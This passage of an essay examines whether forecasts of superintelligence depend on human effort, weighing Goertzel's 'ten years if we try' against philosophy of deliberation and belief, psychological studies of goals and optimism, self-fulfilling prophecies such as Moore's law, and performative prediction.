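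Companies and governments could also decide to slow down. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for leading laboratories to do so together. It says OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Donald Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement. They published the forecast of 2027 partly to persuade people to prevent it from coming true.

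## The argument that the date depends on what people try to do

Unlike Lifland and colleagues, Goertzel wanted his readers to help bring about what he described. The argument of his 2010 essay runs as follows:

1. People make the future by what they do, and do not merely watch it arrive.
2. Society spends almost nothing on bringing about a Singularity.
3. People who expect to succeed try harder, so they are more likely to succeed.
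4. Progress in AI requires thought more than slow physical experiments.
5. A dozen well-chosen researchers, or a hundred independent teams, might therefore be enough.
6. So a Singularity within ten years is plausible if enough people try to achieve it.

Goertzel hedged even this conclusion, admitting that he was not sure ten years was possible.

### How the premises support the conclusion

Hardly anyone would deny that people make the future. This premise matters because people who can affect when the Singularity comes can ask what would bring it forward, as well as when to expect it. But the premise doesn't establish how much difference their efforts would make. People can decide to plant an oak tree, for example, but they can't make it mature in a year.

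The claim about spending provides part of the missing support, because if society already devoted as much as it could to AI, a determined effort would hardly differ from ordinary progress. In 2010, spending could still have increased a great deal. Investment in AI has grown enormously since then, so anyone who repeats the argument today has to show that a much larger effort is still possible and would still help.

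Goertzel illustrated the effect of expecting success with the story of George Dantzig, who as a student solved two open problems in statistics after mistaking them for homework. On this argument, if people spend little on AI partly because they think it cannot succeed, persuading them that it can would increase the effort.

The claim that AI mainly requires thought explains why ten years might be enough. A biologist who tests a treatment for ageing has to wait for animals to grow old, but a programmer can change a program and run it again the same day. The claim has become weaker since 2010, because large neural networks need expensive training and their developers learn much of what they know by training them and looking at the results. These experiments are still faster than a study of ageing, but developers cannot replace them with thought.

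Goertzel gives two versions of a sufficient effort. The version with a dozen researchers depends on choosing the right people and probably the right approach. The version with a hundred independent teams can succeed even if each team is very likely to fail. If each team has a 0.36% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 30% (1 − 0.9964^100 ≈ 0.3).

Together, the premises support the claim that a greater effort would bring the date forward, perhaps by a lot, but they fit five or thirty years as well as they fit ten. Goertzel's estimate of ten years also depended on his judgement of how much work remained, which he based on his own technical ideas about how to build AGI.

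### Why ten years and 2045 can both be right

Kurzweil's best guess is that the Singularity will happen in 2045, given how he expects people to behave. Goertzel thinks it could happen in ten years if they behaved differently.

Suppose that someone in 2010 thought there was a 20% chance of a great effort. She gave a Singularity within ten years a 30% chance if people made the effort and a 2% chance if they did not. Her overall probability of a Singularity by 2020 was then

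0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.06 + 0.016 = 0.076,

or 7.6%. She could agree with Goertzel that ten years was plausible with enough effort and still be 92% confident that it would not happen. She could also give 2045 as the date by which she put the chance at 50%. If no Singularity came by 2020, she would only have to expect a chance of about 2.4% in each later year.

The possibility of a great effort contributes 6 of the 7.6 percentage points in her forecast. If a Singularity had arrived by 2020, she should have been 79% sure that people had made a great effort (0.06 ÷ 0.076). Each percentage point that persuasion adds to the chance of a great effort adds 0.28 points to the chance of a Singularity, which can reach at most 30%. These numbers are invented, but any set in which effort makes a Singularity more likely has the same structure.

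Goertzel and Kurzweil would disagree if Kurzweil thought that even a great effort could not bring the date forward by much. He might think so if AI had to wait for cheap hardware. But his 2029 date for human-level AI depends on how much computing power $1,000 buys, and a well-funded project could spend far more.

### Three meanings of "subjective"

Goertzel called his way of thinking about the date subjective, a word that can have three meanings here:

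- **A personal degree of belief.** One person may give an event a 10% chance and another 30%, although both have the same evidence and neither has made a mistake. All the probabilities in the example are subjective in this sense. So are the forecasts of people who extrapolate trends, because they have to judge which trends will continue.
- **The standpoint of someone deciding what to do.** A person who is choosing treats her own actions as open, and asks what would follow from each of them. An observer treats the same actions as facts to predict.
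- **An estimate coloured by wishes.** A person may think an event is likely, or will happen soon, because she wants it to.

Goertzel's argument requires the reader to take the standpoint of someone deciding whether to join a great effort. She needs some idea of how likely the effort is to succeed before she can decide, but the argument does not require wishful thinking.

The argument that superintelligent AI could arrive in "ten years if we try" concerns a decision about whether to try. Without the condition, it becomes a plain forecast of "ten years", as it did when Goertzel counted down the years in his later talks.

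The premise that people try harder when they expect to succeed can lead to wishful thinking, because it gives them a reason to want to be confident whatever the evidence is. Someone who raises her estimate of the chance of success from 30% to 60% because optimism is useful has learned nothing new about AI. If her optimism does increase effort, she should raise her estimate only by as much as the extra effort improves the chance of success.

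### Can people predict what they are about to decide?

Philosophers have argued about whether someone can forecast a decision while making it. Suppose a doctoral student needs data from another laboratory, and the data has an 80% chance of arriving by March. Of past students who had their data by March, 80% finished by June. Her supervisor multiplies the figures and estimates a 64% chance that she will finish by June. The student knows the same figures, but she also has to decide whether to do the work.

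In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, the philosopher Levi (2007) argues that people should not assign any probabilities to the options they are choosing between. He also defends a weaker version of this claim, that people must regard every option as a serious possibility while they are choosing.

Levi's main argument uses a bet. Suppose the student is deciding whether to write this evening or go to the cinema, and prefers to write. Someone offers her a bet that pays £10 if she writes. She can buy the bet and then write, so she gains at any price below £10 and should be willing to pay almost that much. If the most she will pay measures how probable she thinks it is that she will write, she must be certain that she will. But then going to the cinema is no longer a serious possibility for her, and she has nothing left to decide.

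Levi allows that a person can have such probabilities without contradiction, but argues that they are useless for making the decision. She needs the probabilities of the consequences if she chooses each option, such as the chance of finishing the chapter if she writes this evening.

The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz had objected that a person might doubt whether she would act even after accepting the bet, and so might refuse to pay much for it. Levi replied that the action is then not one of her options, because he defines an option as something a person fully believes she will do if she chooses it.

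This reply narrows the scope of Levi's thesis. The student can choose to open her laptop tonight, but choosing to finish by June doesn't make her sure that she will. Finishing by June is therefore not an option in Levi's sense, so she may assign it a probability. He would only tell her not to assign one to whatever she is currently deciding.

Other philosophers think that even this restriction is too strong. Alan Hájek's *Deliberation welcomes prediction* (2016) rejects the main arguments for it, including the one about bets, and suggests many theoretical uses for probabilities of one's own options. Vavova's *Deliberation and prediction* praises his attack on those arguments but finds the matter more complicated. *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020) takes a middle position. A person who treats her own likely choices as fixed facts may fail to acknowledge that she is responsible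 for them, but she can still make some use of predictions about herself in deciding what to do. For example, a student who expects to waste time at home can decide to work in the library.

In the worked example, the 30% and the 2% are the chances of success with and without a great effort, and Levi allows a decision-maker to use probabilities of this kind. The 20% is the chance that people will make the effort. If one person could decide this alone, Levi would tell her to ignore the 20%, and therefore the 7.6%, and compare 30% with 2%. An observer would still need all the figures.

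### Believing that one will succeed

*Belief and Difficult Action* (Marušić 2012) begins with a conflict between two plausible principles. The first is that people should not believe something if they have evidence that it is likely to be false. The second is that a decision is serious only if the person believes she will carry it out. Someone who decides to quit smoking knows that most people need several attempts, often eight to ten. If she believes she will succeed, she goes against the evidence. If she tells her friends that she has decided to quit but will probably fail, she does not seem to have decided seriously.

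He thinks the conflict remains even when the belief is a probability. Someone who thinks a train has a 66% chance of being on time cannot sincerely tell a friend that it will be on time. Similarly, someone who gives her marriage a 66% chance of lasting cannot sincerely promise to stay for life.

Marušić concludes that people may believe they will do something difficult, even though the evidence is against it, if they have good reasons to do it and it is up to them. He defines something as up to a person if she can fail only by ceasing to try. Quitting smoking is up to a person in this sense, but getting into Yale Law School is not, because an applicant can try as hard as possible and still lose to better candidates.

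In *Agency and Evidence*, Marušić and Schwenkler apply this distinction to a runner who has an 80% chance of getting a place in a marathon through a lottery. If she gets one, she also has an 80% chance of actually running. A bookmaker would treat the two uncertainties the same way, but the runner should not. She can plan to run if she wins a place, but it makes no sense for her to decide to run on condition that she runs.

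The student is in a similar position. She can tell her supervisor, "I'll finish by June if the data arrive by March", and she can predict whether the data will arrive as she would predict any other event. If the rest of the work is up to her, she should not add that she has a 20% chance of giving up. Her supervisor can still believe there is a 20% chance that she will, and can sensibly book the examiners for a later date.

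Marušić and Schwenkler think that she should still take the 20% into account, because evidence of difficulty should affect which goals a person chooses and how she pursues them. The runner might join a training group because most people who train alone give up, and the student might agree on weekly deadlines. Marušić and Schwenkler also do not claim that the runner or the student *knows* she will succeed. They compare the runner to someone who has done a long calculation correctly but learns that people like her often make mistakes. Until that person has ruled out a mistake, she does not know that her answer is right.

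Marušić and Schwenkler also distinguish good reasons for giving up from bad ones. A sprained ankle is a good reason for the runner not to race, but merely wanting to stay in bed is not. A commitment to "really, really try" for ten years could work the same way. It would rule out stopping because people had lost interest, but they could still stop if the method proved ineffective or dangerous.

The most uncomfortable consequence of Marušić's view is that a person who has made a difficult decision must not conclude that she will probably fail, even though her evidence supports that conclusion, because her beliefs would then be inconsistent. He accepts this even for Saint Peter, who should keep believing that he will not deny Christ even after Christ has told him that he will. Marušić expects some readers to take this as proof that his view is wrong, but he thinks the alternatives are worse.

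### Why superintelligence is not like quitting smoking

Whether finishing is up to the student depends on what kind of thesis she is writing. If she has her data and only has to write them up, she will finish as long as she keeps working, barring illness or accident. If the thesis requires her to prove a mathematical conjecture, she may work for years and fail because the conjecture is false or the proof requires ideas that nobody has. In that case, Marušić's argument allows her to believe that she will keep trying, but not that she will find a proof by June.

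Building superintelligence within ten years is much more like the proof. Researchers could work as hard as possible for all ten years and still fail, so by Marušić's definition it is not up to them. They can decide to make the effort, and may believe that they will keep it up even if similar projects have often collapsed. But they need ordinary evidence for the 30% chance that the effort succeeds.

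Marušić does allow a person to ignore some possible causes of failure. A bride can promise a lifelong marriage even though her husband might leave her, because everyone at the wedding understands that the promise leaves this possibility aside. Goertzel could similarly leave aside the possibility that the science is too hard. But his claim would then become "we can do it in ten years if it can be done in ten years", which is true but gives no information about the date.

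"If we really, really try" also resembles a decision only to try, which Marušić thinks does not adequately avoid the conflict about difficult actions. Trying to quit smoking is as difficult as quitting if it means refusing every cigarette, and deciding to try commits the smoker to little if it allows a cigarette whenever the smoker really wants one. *Promising to Try* (2015) replies to this argument and asks what someone who promises to try commits herself to and what others should expect from her.

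When success is not up to a person, trying is different from succeeding, so it makes sense to promise to try. An applicant to Yale can promise to study hard, and researchers can promise ten years of work. But the promise must still commit them to something specific. A great effort that ends as soon as funders lose interest would fail Marušić's test. Such an effort is hard to sustain for ten years, which is a reason to give it only a modest probability, such as the 20% in the example.

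### Who "we" are

Marušić and Levi write about one person who controls her own actions. Goertzel's "we" includes researchers, funders and governments, who have different aims and do not decide together. A programmer who reads the essay cannot decide for humanity to make a great effort. She has to predict everyone else's decisions, which are like the student's missing data. So she should use something close to the 7.6%, adjusted for the small difference her own work makes. If she reasons as though she controlled the whole effort, she will greatly overestimate the chance of success.

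Goertzel's fifth premise is a partial answer. A dozen researchers can talk to one another, agree on a plan and hold each other to it, so they can act almost as one person. Marušić (2013), in *Promising against the Evidence*, argues that people can responsibly promise to do difficult things that are up to them. The members of such a group could therefore promise one another ten years of work. A government or a rich company that could pay for the whole effort is also close to a single decision-maker, and can compare 30% with 2%.

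However, this answer weakens another part of the argument. The smaller the effort needed, the harder it is to believe that nobody has already made it. If a dozen good researchers are enough, low spending by society as a whole does not explain why no one has succeeded. Goertzel could reply that the dozen must be well chosen and work on the right problem, but then he needs a way to recognise the right people before they succeed.

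### What a failed effort would prove

If ten years pass without a Singularity, a defender of the essay can say that people did not try hard enough. This defence is fair if the condition was clear from the start. Doctors can say that a drug works only if patients take it, because counting the pills shows whether they did. Goertzel's condition is much vaguer. A dozen researchers and a hundred teams are very different efforts, and "really, really try" does not specify a minimum budget or number of hours.

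Even a clear test would not settle the matter quickly. Suppose a reader considers an optimist and a sceptic equally likely to be right. The optimist gives a great effort a 30% chance of success within ten years, and the sceptic gives it 2%. The optimist therefore gives failure a 70% chance, and the sceptic gives it 98%. If people make the effort and fail, the reader should raise her probability that the sceptic is right from 50% to 0.98 ÷ (0.98 + 0.70), or about 58%. After three such failures, it should be about 73%, assuming the efforts were independent. If the first effort succeeded instead, she should give the optimist about 94%.

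A failed programme would therefore be only weak evidence against Goertzel's claim, because he claimed only that success was plausible. If he had said that a great effort had a 90% chance of success, one failure would have left the reader about 91% confident that the sceptic was right. His caution makes the claim easier to defend, but it also gives a funder less reason to rely on it.

People can test the premises without waiting ten years. They can measure how much society spends on AI, how much of a project's time goes into experiments, and whether extra researchers speed up the work. If extra effort makes little difference over two or three years, that is evidence against the view that the date depends on effort, although a project that depends on one important idea might show no progress until someone has it.

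### Obstacles that effort cannot remove

Superintelligence might also depend on a discovery that nobody can make within ten years, however many people look for it. In the 3:AM interview *evidence agency and bad faith*, Marušić says that promising something difficult is very different from promising something impossible, because what is impossible is not up to us. Nobody knows beforehand whether building superintelligence in ten years is difficult or impossible. Goertzel concedes this when he says that he is not sure it is possible.

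An obstacle of this kind matters most for the version with a hundred teams. The 30% chance calculated above that at least one team would succeed assumes that each team succeeds or fails independently. If there is instead a 50% chance that every team lacks the same essential discovery, the chance of success falls to 15%. A hundred more teams would raise it to about 25%, but no number of teams could raise it above 50%.

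Goertzel could answer that a greater effort would at least reveal the obstacle sooner, and that researchers cannot start to remove it until they know what it is. That is a good reason to try, even for someone who doubts that ten years is enough. It is also a reason to expect the effort to shorten the wait, though by how much depends on the obstacle.

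## Whether believing it possible makes it more likely

Goertzel defended his premise about expecting success by arguing that people who assume a Singularity within ten years is impossible guarantee their own failure, while people who assume it is possible may succeed.

The claim about failure fits one person working alone better than it fits a whole society. Hardly anyone spends years on something they are sure is impossible, but a sceptic who refuses to work on AI does not stop others from working on it. Researchers also sometimes find what they were not looking for. For example, developers trained language models to predict the next word in a text, then found that the models could also translate.

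The claim about success is hard to dispute because it is so weak. People may work on a project without being sure of success, even if they give it only a 5% chance, as long as the reward is large enough. Investors in start-ups routinely take such chances. To try, people only need to believe that the chance is worth taking. Goertzel's case for optimism depends on the stronger claim that confidence beyond that point makes success more likely. His evidence was the story of George Dantzig.

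### Dantzig's homework

In a 1984 conversation, George Dantzig, the mathematician who later invented linear programming, recalled arriving late to a class by the statistician Jerzy Neyman during his first year at Berkeley and copying two problems from the blackboard, thinking they were homework (Albers, Reid and Dantzig, 1986, *An Interview with George B. Dantzig*, *College Mathematics Journal*). They seemed a little harder than usual, and when he handed them in a few days later, he apologised for taking so long. About six weeks after that, Neyman woke him early one Sunday, having just written an introduction to one of the solutions so that he could send it off for publication. Both were famous unsolved problems. *George B. Dantzig (1914–2005)*, by Cottle, Johnson and Wets, confirms that they were open and that the two solutions made up his whole 57-page thesis.

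Goertzel quotes Dantzig as saying that if he had known what the problems were, he would probably have become discouraged and never solved them. The words come from the interview, but Dantzig was stating the moral of a sermon by Robert Schuller, a Californian minister who preached positive thinking. The two had once sat next to each other on a plane, and Schuller later asked permission to put Dantzig's story in a book. Dantzig called the published version "a bit garbled and exaggerated but essentially correct" and explained its moral in the first person, without saying whether he agreed with it. According to the fact-checking site Snopes, Schuller's exaggerations included turning the homework into a final exam with ten problems, two of them supposedly unsolvable, and claiming that even Einstein had failed to solve those two.

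Other details in the interview count against the moral. Around 1950, the statistician Abraham Wald was about to publish a paper when someone pointed out that its main result was the same as Dantzig's second solution. Wald was writing for a research journal, so he had solved the problem without mistaking it for homework. Dantzig was also exceptionally well prepared. As a schoolboy he had worked through more than ten thousand geometry problems from his father, which he thought had done more than anything else to develop his analytical power.

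His first solution is an odd example of believing in the possible, because it was a proof that something is impossible. Statisticians use "Student's" test to check a hypothesis about the average of a population. The test's power, or chance of detecting a false hypothesis, depends on how much the population varies, which they usually don't know. *On the Non-Existence of Tests of "Student's" Hypothesis* (Dantzig, 1940) credits P. L. Hsu with the idea of looking for tests whose power doesn't depend on this variation, and proves that no useful one exists for a sample of fixed size. The proof showed researchers that they would have to drop the assumption of a fixed size. Five years later Charles Stein did so by taking a first sample to estimate the variation and using it to decide how large the second should be.

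People also still tell the story because it ended well. Neyman happened to choose two problems that a very good student could solve. If he had written down the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that mathematicians had already failed to prove for eighty years, Dantzig would have failed too, and nobody would have preached about him. Suppose that a thousand students have mistaken an open problem for homework, and that each had a 0.1% chance of solving it whatever they believed. The chance that at least one succeeded is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. A story like Dantzig's is therefore unsurprising even if belief makes no difference.

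### Experiments on goals and confidence

Testing whether belief matters requires comparing people who differ in their beliefs but are otherwise alike. Psychologists have made many comparisons of roughly this kind, but none involving a ten-year research programme.

The results most favourable to Goertzel come from research on goals, which Edwin Locke and Gary Latham reviewed in *American Psychologist* in 2002. In a typical experiment, researchers give some people a specific, difficult target and tell others to do their best. The studies covered more than 100 tasks and 40,000 participants. According to the meta-analyses (statistical summaries of many studies) that Locke and Latham cite, people with such targets did better by 0.42 to 0.80 standard deviations. With an advantage of half a standard deviation, the average person with a target outperforms about 69% of those without one. A ten-year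 target may therefore motivate a research team more than the aim of succeeding some day.

Goals help less as tasks become more complex. Robert Wood, Anthony Mento and Locke found in 1987 that goals helped most with easy tasks, such as reacting quickly, and least with complex ones, including scientific and engineering work. Hard targets can even do harm while people are still learning. When Ruth Kanfer and Phillip Ackerman (1989) gave them to Air Force trainees learning a simulation of air traffic control, a target set early in training lowered performance, apparently because thinking about the score distracted trainees from learning the task.

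Aiming for a goal is also different from believing you will reach it. Someone can aim for a target that she has only a 10% chance of reaching, and people with the hardest targets tend to perform best, even though they are the least likely to reach them. Locke and Latham report that confidence helps among people with the same target, though some people are more confident because they are more able.

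Traci Sitzmann and Gillian Yeo tried to separate confidence from ability in a 2013 meta-analysis of studies that measured the same people repeatedly. After they allowed for people's general improvement over time, earlier performance correlated with later confidence at about 0.30, but confidence correlated with later performance at only about 0.06. On this evidence, the effect of success on confidence is much larger than the reverse.

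Other people's expectations might matter more than one's own. Robert Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson tested the effect of teachers' expectations in a Californian elementary school and described the results in *Pygmalion in the Classroom* (1968). They told teachers that a test had identified about a fifth of the pupils as likely to make sudden progress, but they had chosen those pupils at random. After eight months, the chosen children had gained about 12 IQ points and the others about 8. Nearly all of the difference came from the two youngest grades, where it was about 15 points in first grade and 10 in second.

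Later reviewers disagreed about the size of such effects. In 1978 Rosenthal and Donald Rubin summarised 345 experiments on many kinds of expectation, including laboratory researchers' expectations of their subjects, and found an average effect of about 0.7 standard deviations. In 1984 Stephen Raudenbush reviewed only the 18 experiments on teachers' expectations and pupils' IQ, and found an average of about 0.1. The effect was close to zero when teachers had already known their pupils for more than two weeks. Lee Jussim and Kent Harber concluded in 2005 that teachers' expectations have real but usually small effects, and that these expectations predict pupils' results mainly because they are accurate. Funders who have followed AI for years are like teachers who already know their pupils, so a confident speech should influence them less than it influences newcomers.

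Optimism can also lower effort. Gabriele Oettingen distinguishes expecting a good outcome (judging it likely) from fantasising about it (enjoying the thought of it). She and Thomas Wadden (1991) followed 25 women through a year of a weight-loss programme. Those who expected to succeed lost about 12 kilograms more than those who didn't, but those with the most positive daydreams lost about 11 kilograms less than those with more negative ones. Oettingen and Doris Mayer (2002) found a similar pattern among German graduates looking for work. Those who daydreamed most about success sent fewer applications and, two years later, had received fewer offers.

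These two studies were not experiments, and a graduate with an excellent degree has good reason to be optimistic. But Heather Kappes and Oettingen (2011) found in experiments that people had less energy after imagining an ideal future. A talk that dwells on the wonders of a positive Singularity could therefore leave its audience less inclined to work towards it than a talk about the obstacles would.

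Enthusiasts are also likely to underestimate how long their own projects will take, a tendency that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named the planning fallacy. Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross (1994) asked 37 students when they would finish their honours theses. On average, the students predicted 34 days and took 56. Only about 30% finished by their predicted date, and the average time was longer than even their average worst-case estimate.

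An optimistic prediction might still be useful if it makes people finish sooner. Buehler, Johanna Peetz and Griffin tested this in 2010 by leading some participants to predict earlier finish dates than others. Those participants finished sooner if they could do the task in one sitting. On tasks that took several sessions, they tended to start sooner but did not finish sooner, because there was time for interruptions and other commitments to intervene, as there would be in a ten-year research programme.

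### The climber and the shipowner

The experiments concern average effects, but the philosopher William James described a case in which belief could decide the outcome. In *The Sentiment of Rationality*, reprinted in his 1897 book *The Will to Believe*, he imagines climbing in the Alps and getting stuck where he can escape only by a terrible leap. He has no evidence that he can make it, because he has never made one like it. If he trusts himself, his confidence steadies his feet. If he dwells on his doubts, he hesitates, jumps in despair and falls. James concludes that it would be foolish not to believe what he needs to be true.

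In the book's title essay, he says people may believe more than the evidence supports only when evidence cannot settle the question and the choice is "living, forced and momentous". A choice is living if both alternatives are credible to the person, forced if she cannot avoid choosing, and momentous if a lot depends on it.

W. K. Clifford, a mathematician, had defended the opposite rule in *The Ethics of Belief* (1877), writing that "it is wrong always, everywhere, and for anyone, to believe anything upon insufficient evidence". His example is a shipowner who doubts whether an old ship is seaworthy, talks himself out of his doubts and sends it to sea full of emigrants. Clifford holds him responsible for the deaths when it sinks. He adds that the owner would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely, because he had no right to believe it was seaworthy on the evidence he had.

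The climber risks his own life and has no time to investigate, whereas the shipowner risks other people's lives and could have had the ship inspected. A decision to pursue superintelligence resembles the shipowner's on both points. Evidence about AI keeps arriving, and people can fund part of a programme, look at the results and decide again, so the choice is hardly forced in James's sense. If superintelligence might be dangerous, many of the people at risk never agreed to take part.

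Even in the climber's case, the argument justifies less confidence than James suggests. Suppose his chance of clearing the gap is 40% if he is sure he will fall and 80% if he is sure he will make it, and rises steadily in between. If *c* is the probability he gives to success, his actual chance is

0.4 + 0.4*c*.

His belief is accurate when it equals this chance, which happens at *c* = 0.4 ÷ 0.6, or about 67%. He can believe that much without going beyond the evidence, provided he knows how his confidence affects him. Making himself certain would raise his chance by another 13 points, to 80%, but his belief would then be false. With his life at stake, that may well be the better choice. The optimist in the earlier example, however, gave a great effort only a 30% chance of success. If even complete confidence leads only to that chance, the belief that superintelligence will *probably* arrive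 within ten years stays false however much work it inspires.

A middle course is to act on a hypothesis without considering it any more probable. Clifford himself thought people often have a duty to act on probabilities before the evidence justifies belief, because acting is how they get more evidence. A drug company can give a compound a 10% chance of working and still run the trial as carefully as if it were certain to succeed. Similarly, a funder who gives a ten-year AI programme a 5% chance of success should support it if 5% of the value of success exceeds the cost plus the expected harm. The funder can stop if the evidence gets worse.

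The middle course gives up any benefit that comes from confidence itself. The climber who is 67% confident may tremble more than the one who is certain. A research leader who tells recruits that the project will probably fail may lose them to a rival who promises success. Leaders therefore have a reason to sound more confident in public than they are, and their public statements can influence many more people than their private beliefs do.

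### When predictions change events

The sociologist Robert Merton introduced the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in a 1948 essay of that name. He imagined a sound bank whose customers hear a rumour that it is about to fail. They rush to withdraw their money before the others do, and the bank runs out of cash and fails. In Merton's strict sense, a self-fulfilling prophecy starts out false and becomes true because of the behaviour it causes. He contrasted the bank with Halley's comet, whose orbit does not depend on what astronomers predict.

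A prediction can also prevent itself from coming true. In a 1936 essay, Merton gave the example of Karl Marx's forecast that wealth would become ever more concentrated and the masses ever poorer. Merton argued that socialist preaching helped to spread trade unions, which slowed the development Marx had predicted.

Depositors start a run because each worries about what the others will do. James had described a similar situation in *The Will to Believe*. A few robbers can loot a train because they count on one another, while each passenger fears that nobody will support her if she resists. If every passenger believed the others would resist with her, they would all resist, and nobody would try to rob trains. The passengers are a better model than the climber for Goertzel's "we", because its members also have to guess what the others will do.

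The passengers' situation differs from the climber's in that two opposite beliefs can both be accurate. The passengers will resist if they all expect resistance, and won't if none of them do. No amount of evidence about their courage shows which will happen. Unlike private confidence, a public forecast can give each person an idea of what the others are likely to expect.

### How Moore's law became a target

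The semiconductor industry gives the best-documented example of a technology forecast that made itself more likely to come true. Gordon Moore observed in 1965 that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, and in 1975 he changed his forecast to every two years. The observation gradually became a plan, and Sarma and colleagues quote Moore as calling it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because every company knew it would fall behind unless it kept to the curve. They take the remark from a 2004 dissertation, which took it from a chapter Moore published in 1996.

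Competition was one reason, and coordination between suppliers was another. A new generation of chips needs new lenses, chemicals, testing machines and design software, which different companies make and which take years to develop. A lens maker that finishes three years before the others can't sell its lenses until they are ready. In the 1990s the US Semiconductor Industry Association therefore began to publish roadmaps that set out what each generation would require and when, with Moore's law as the baseline. Each supplier could then invest, expecting the others to be ready at the same time.

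Once the dates were public, companies treated them as targets to beat, which sped up the progress being forecast. The 1994 roadmap scheduled chips with features 0.18 micrometres wide for 2001, and the 1997 edition brought that date forward to 1999.

The prophecy doesn't explain all of this progress. In Kurzweil's data, the computing power a dollar could buy was growing exponentially long before Moore made his prediction in 1965, so people weren't yet trying to keep up with it. Shared expectations also didn't overcome physical limits. Processor clock speeds stopped rising quickly in the mid-2000s because faster chips became too hot, although the whole industry had wanted and expected the rise to continue.

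The roadmap still matters for forecasts based on hardware trends. For at least part of the period that Bostrom and Kurzweil relied on, the curve was steady partly because thousands of engineers and investors believed in it and organised their work around it. If they had stopped believing in it, the curve might have flattened even without a new physical obstacle.

### A forecast that moves its own date

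Computer scientists have studied the same problem in machine learning. A bank that uses a model to decide who gets a loan changes how applicants behave, for example, and so changes the data on which it will train the next model. In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic and colleagues call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. They write the expected error of a model with settings θ as

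PR(θ) = E[ℓ(*Z*; θ)], with *Z* drawn from *D*(θ),

where ℓ measures the error on an outcome *Z*. In ordinary machine learning, outcomes come from a fixed distribution *D*. Here the distribution *D*(θ) depends on the model. A model is *performatively stable* if it is the best fit to the outcomes that it brings about itself.

A simple example with invented numbers applies this to AI. Suppose superintelligence would take 30 years if forecasters announced 30 years. For each year by which they shorten the announced wait, investors spend enough extra money to shorten the real wait by six months. If *F* is the announced wait, the real wait is

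*T* = 30 + 0.5 × (*F* − 30).

If a forecaster says superintelligence will arrive in 10 years, and this causes it to arrive in 20 years instead of 30, her forecast is wrong by ten years but has also brought the date forward by ten years. If she could run history again and announce 20 years, the wait would be 25. If she then announced 25, it would be 27.5. With further corrections, her forecasts would approach 30 years, the only forecast that would come true. The table compares this with two other ways people might react, assuming a wait of between 8 and 60 years.

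| Effect of announcing a date one year earlier | Real wait if the forecast is 10 years | If it is 20 years | If it is 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment shortens the wait by 6 months | 20 | 25 | 30 |
| Alarm and regulation lengthen it by 6 months | 40 | 35 | 30 |
| Investment shortens the wait by 18 months | 8 | 15 | 30 |

When alarm is the main reaction, an early forecast defeats itself. When investors react very strongly, small differences in the forecast grow. A forecast of 20 years leads to arrival in 15, and a corrected forecast of 15 leads to arrival in 8, the minimum. A forecast of 8 then comes true. Starting from 35 years, the same corrections would lead to a forecast of 60, which would also come true. Only when investors react this strongly could a change in expectations move the arrival date from late to early and keep it there.

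Perdomo and colleagues prove that this difference holds more generally. A forecaster who keeps correcting her prediction will settle on a single stable one if ε < γ/β, where ε measures how strongly outcomes react to predictions, and γ and β describe the shape of the error function. With squared error, the condition here is that announcing a date one year earlier must move the real date by less than a year.

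Nobody has measured how much forecasts affect when superintelligence arrives. The earlier calculation from METR's time horizons gives a rough idea of how much investment matters. If spending on hardware merely stopped growing, AI would reach year-long tasks about a year and a half later. But most investors have many reasons for their decisions besides published forecasts, such as AI companies' revenue, so any single forecast probably has a much smaller effect.

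A conditional forecast, such as "twenty-five years if investment doubles, thirty if it doesn't", avoids part of the problem because it can be accurate however investors react to it.

### Do AI forecasts affect AI?

Sarma and colleagues write that optimistic forecasts of AGI attract money and talent, which may speed up its development, and that pessimistic forecasts may slow it down. This is plausible, but they cite no evidence for it, and the example they document is Moore's law rather than AGI. The missing evidence matters more because language models drafted most of their text, so readers can't treat the claim as experts reporting their own experience. They also describe a risk that exists whether or not forecasts change the pace of development. Forecasters and AI companies move in the same social circles, so an error can spread through the whole group and look like independent agreement.

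Some better evidence comes from the founding of the laboratories. In *Genius Makers* (2021), the journalist Cade Metz describes how Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg used the 2010 Singularity Summit to reach the investor Peter Thiel when they were starting the AI company DeepMind. Thiel became one of their first backers. Goertzel had given versions of his talk at the same series of conferences. In February 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI. Altman said that Yudkowsky had interested many people in the subject, helped DeepMind get funding and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI.

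This is one executive's opinion about a critic, and perhaps partly a taunt. If Altman is right, it supports Goertzel's view that persuading people to take AGI seriously can bring it closer. It would also show that speakers have little control over how people act on their words, since Yudkowsky had spent years warning that AGI could kill everyone.

Hassabis, who now runs Google DeepMind, has acknowledged choosing some of his words for their effect. In May 2026 he closed a Google conference by saying that humanity stood in the "foothills of the singularity", a line Google had debated beforehand. According to Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026), he said afterwards that some of his terms were "a little bit provocative", partly because he wanted governments, economists and the public to prepare with more urgency. He did not say that he had changed his date for AGI to alarm people, and he told Semafor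 that he had wanted to be authentic about what he thought.

An audience cannot easily tell a sincere estimate from language meant to make people act, especially when the speaker's company also benefits from investors' excitement. Hassabis said that safety work needed to speed up, and he wanted people to respond with safety measures. The same phrase could equally persuade a rival company to spend more.

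Critics have made this complaint about *AI 2027*, the scenario that Kokotajlo's group published as a warning. Saffron Huang, a researcher at Anthropic, argued in April 2025 that it made a frightening outcome more likely by making it seem unavoidable and obscuring the points at which people could still act. The group can reply that it also wrote an ending in which the leading company slows down, and that nobody can prevent a danger without hearing about it. The race had also begun before the scenario appeared. OpenAI and its partners had announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on data centres, more than two months earlier, in January 2025.

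The effect is hard to predict, partly because it depends on what readers expect others to do. US Vice President JD Vance told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat in May 2025 that he had read the scenario. When Douthat asked whether the government could pause AI development if it seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause as well. Like James's passengers, he was wondering what everyone else would do. A government that expects superintelligence soon has a reason to hurry if it thinks its rivals will keep going, but a reason to stop if it thinks they would stop too.

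## Whether more money and effort bring the date forward

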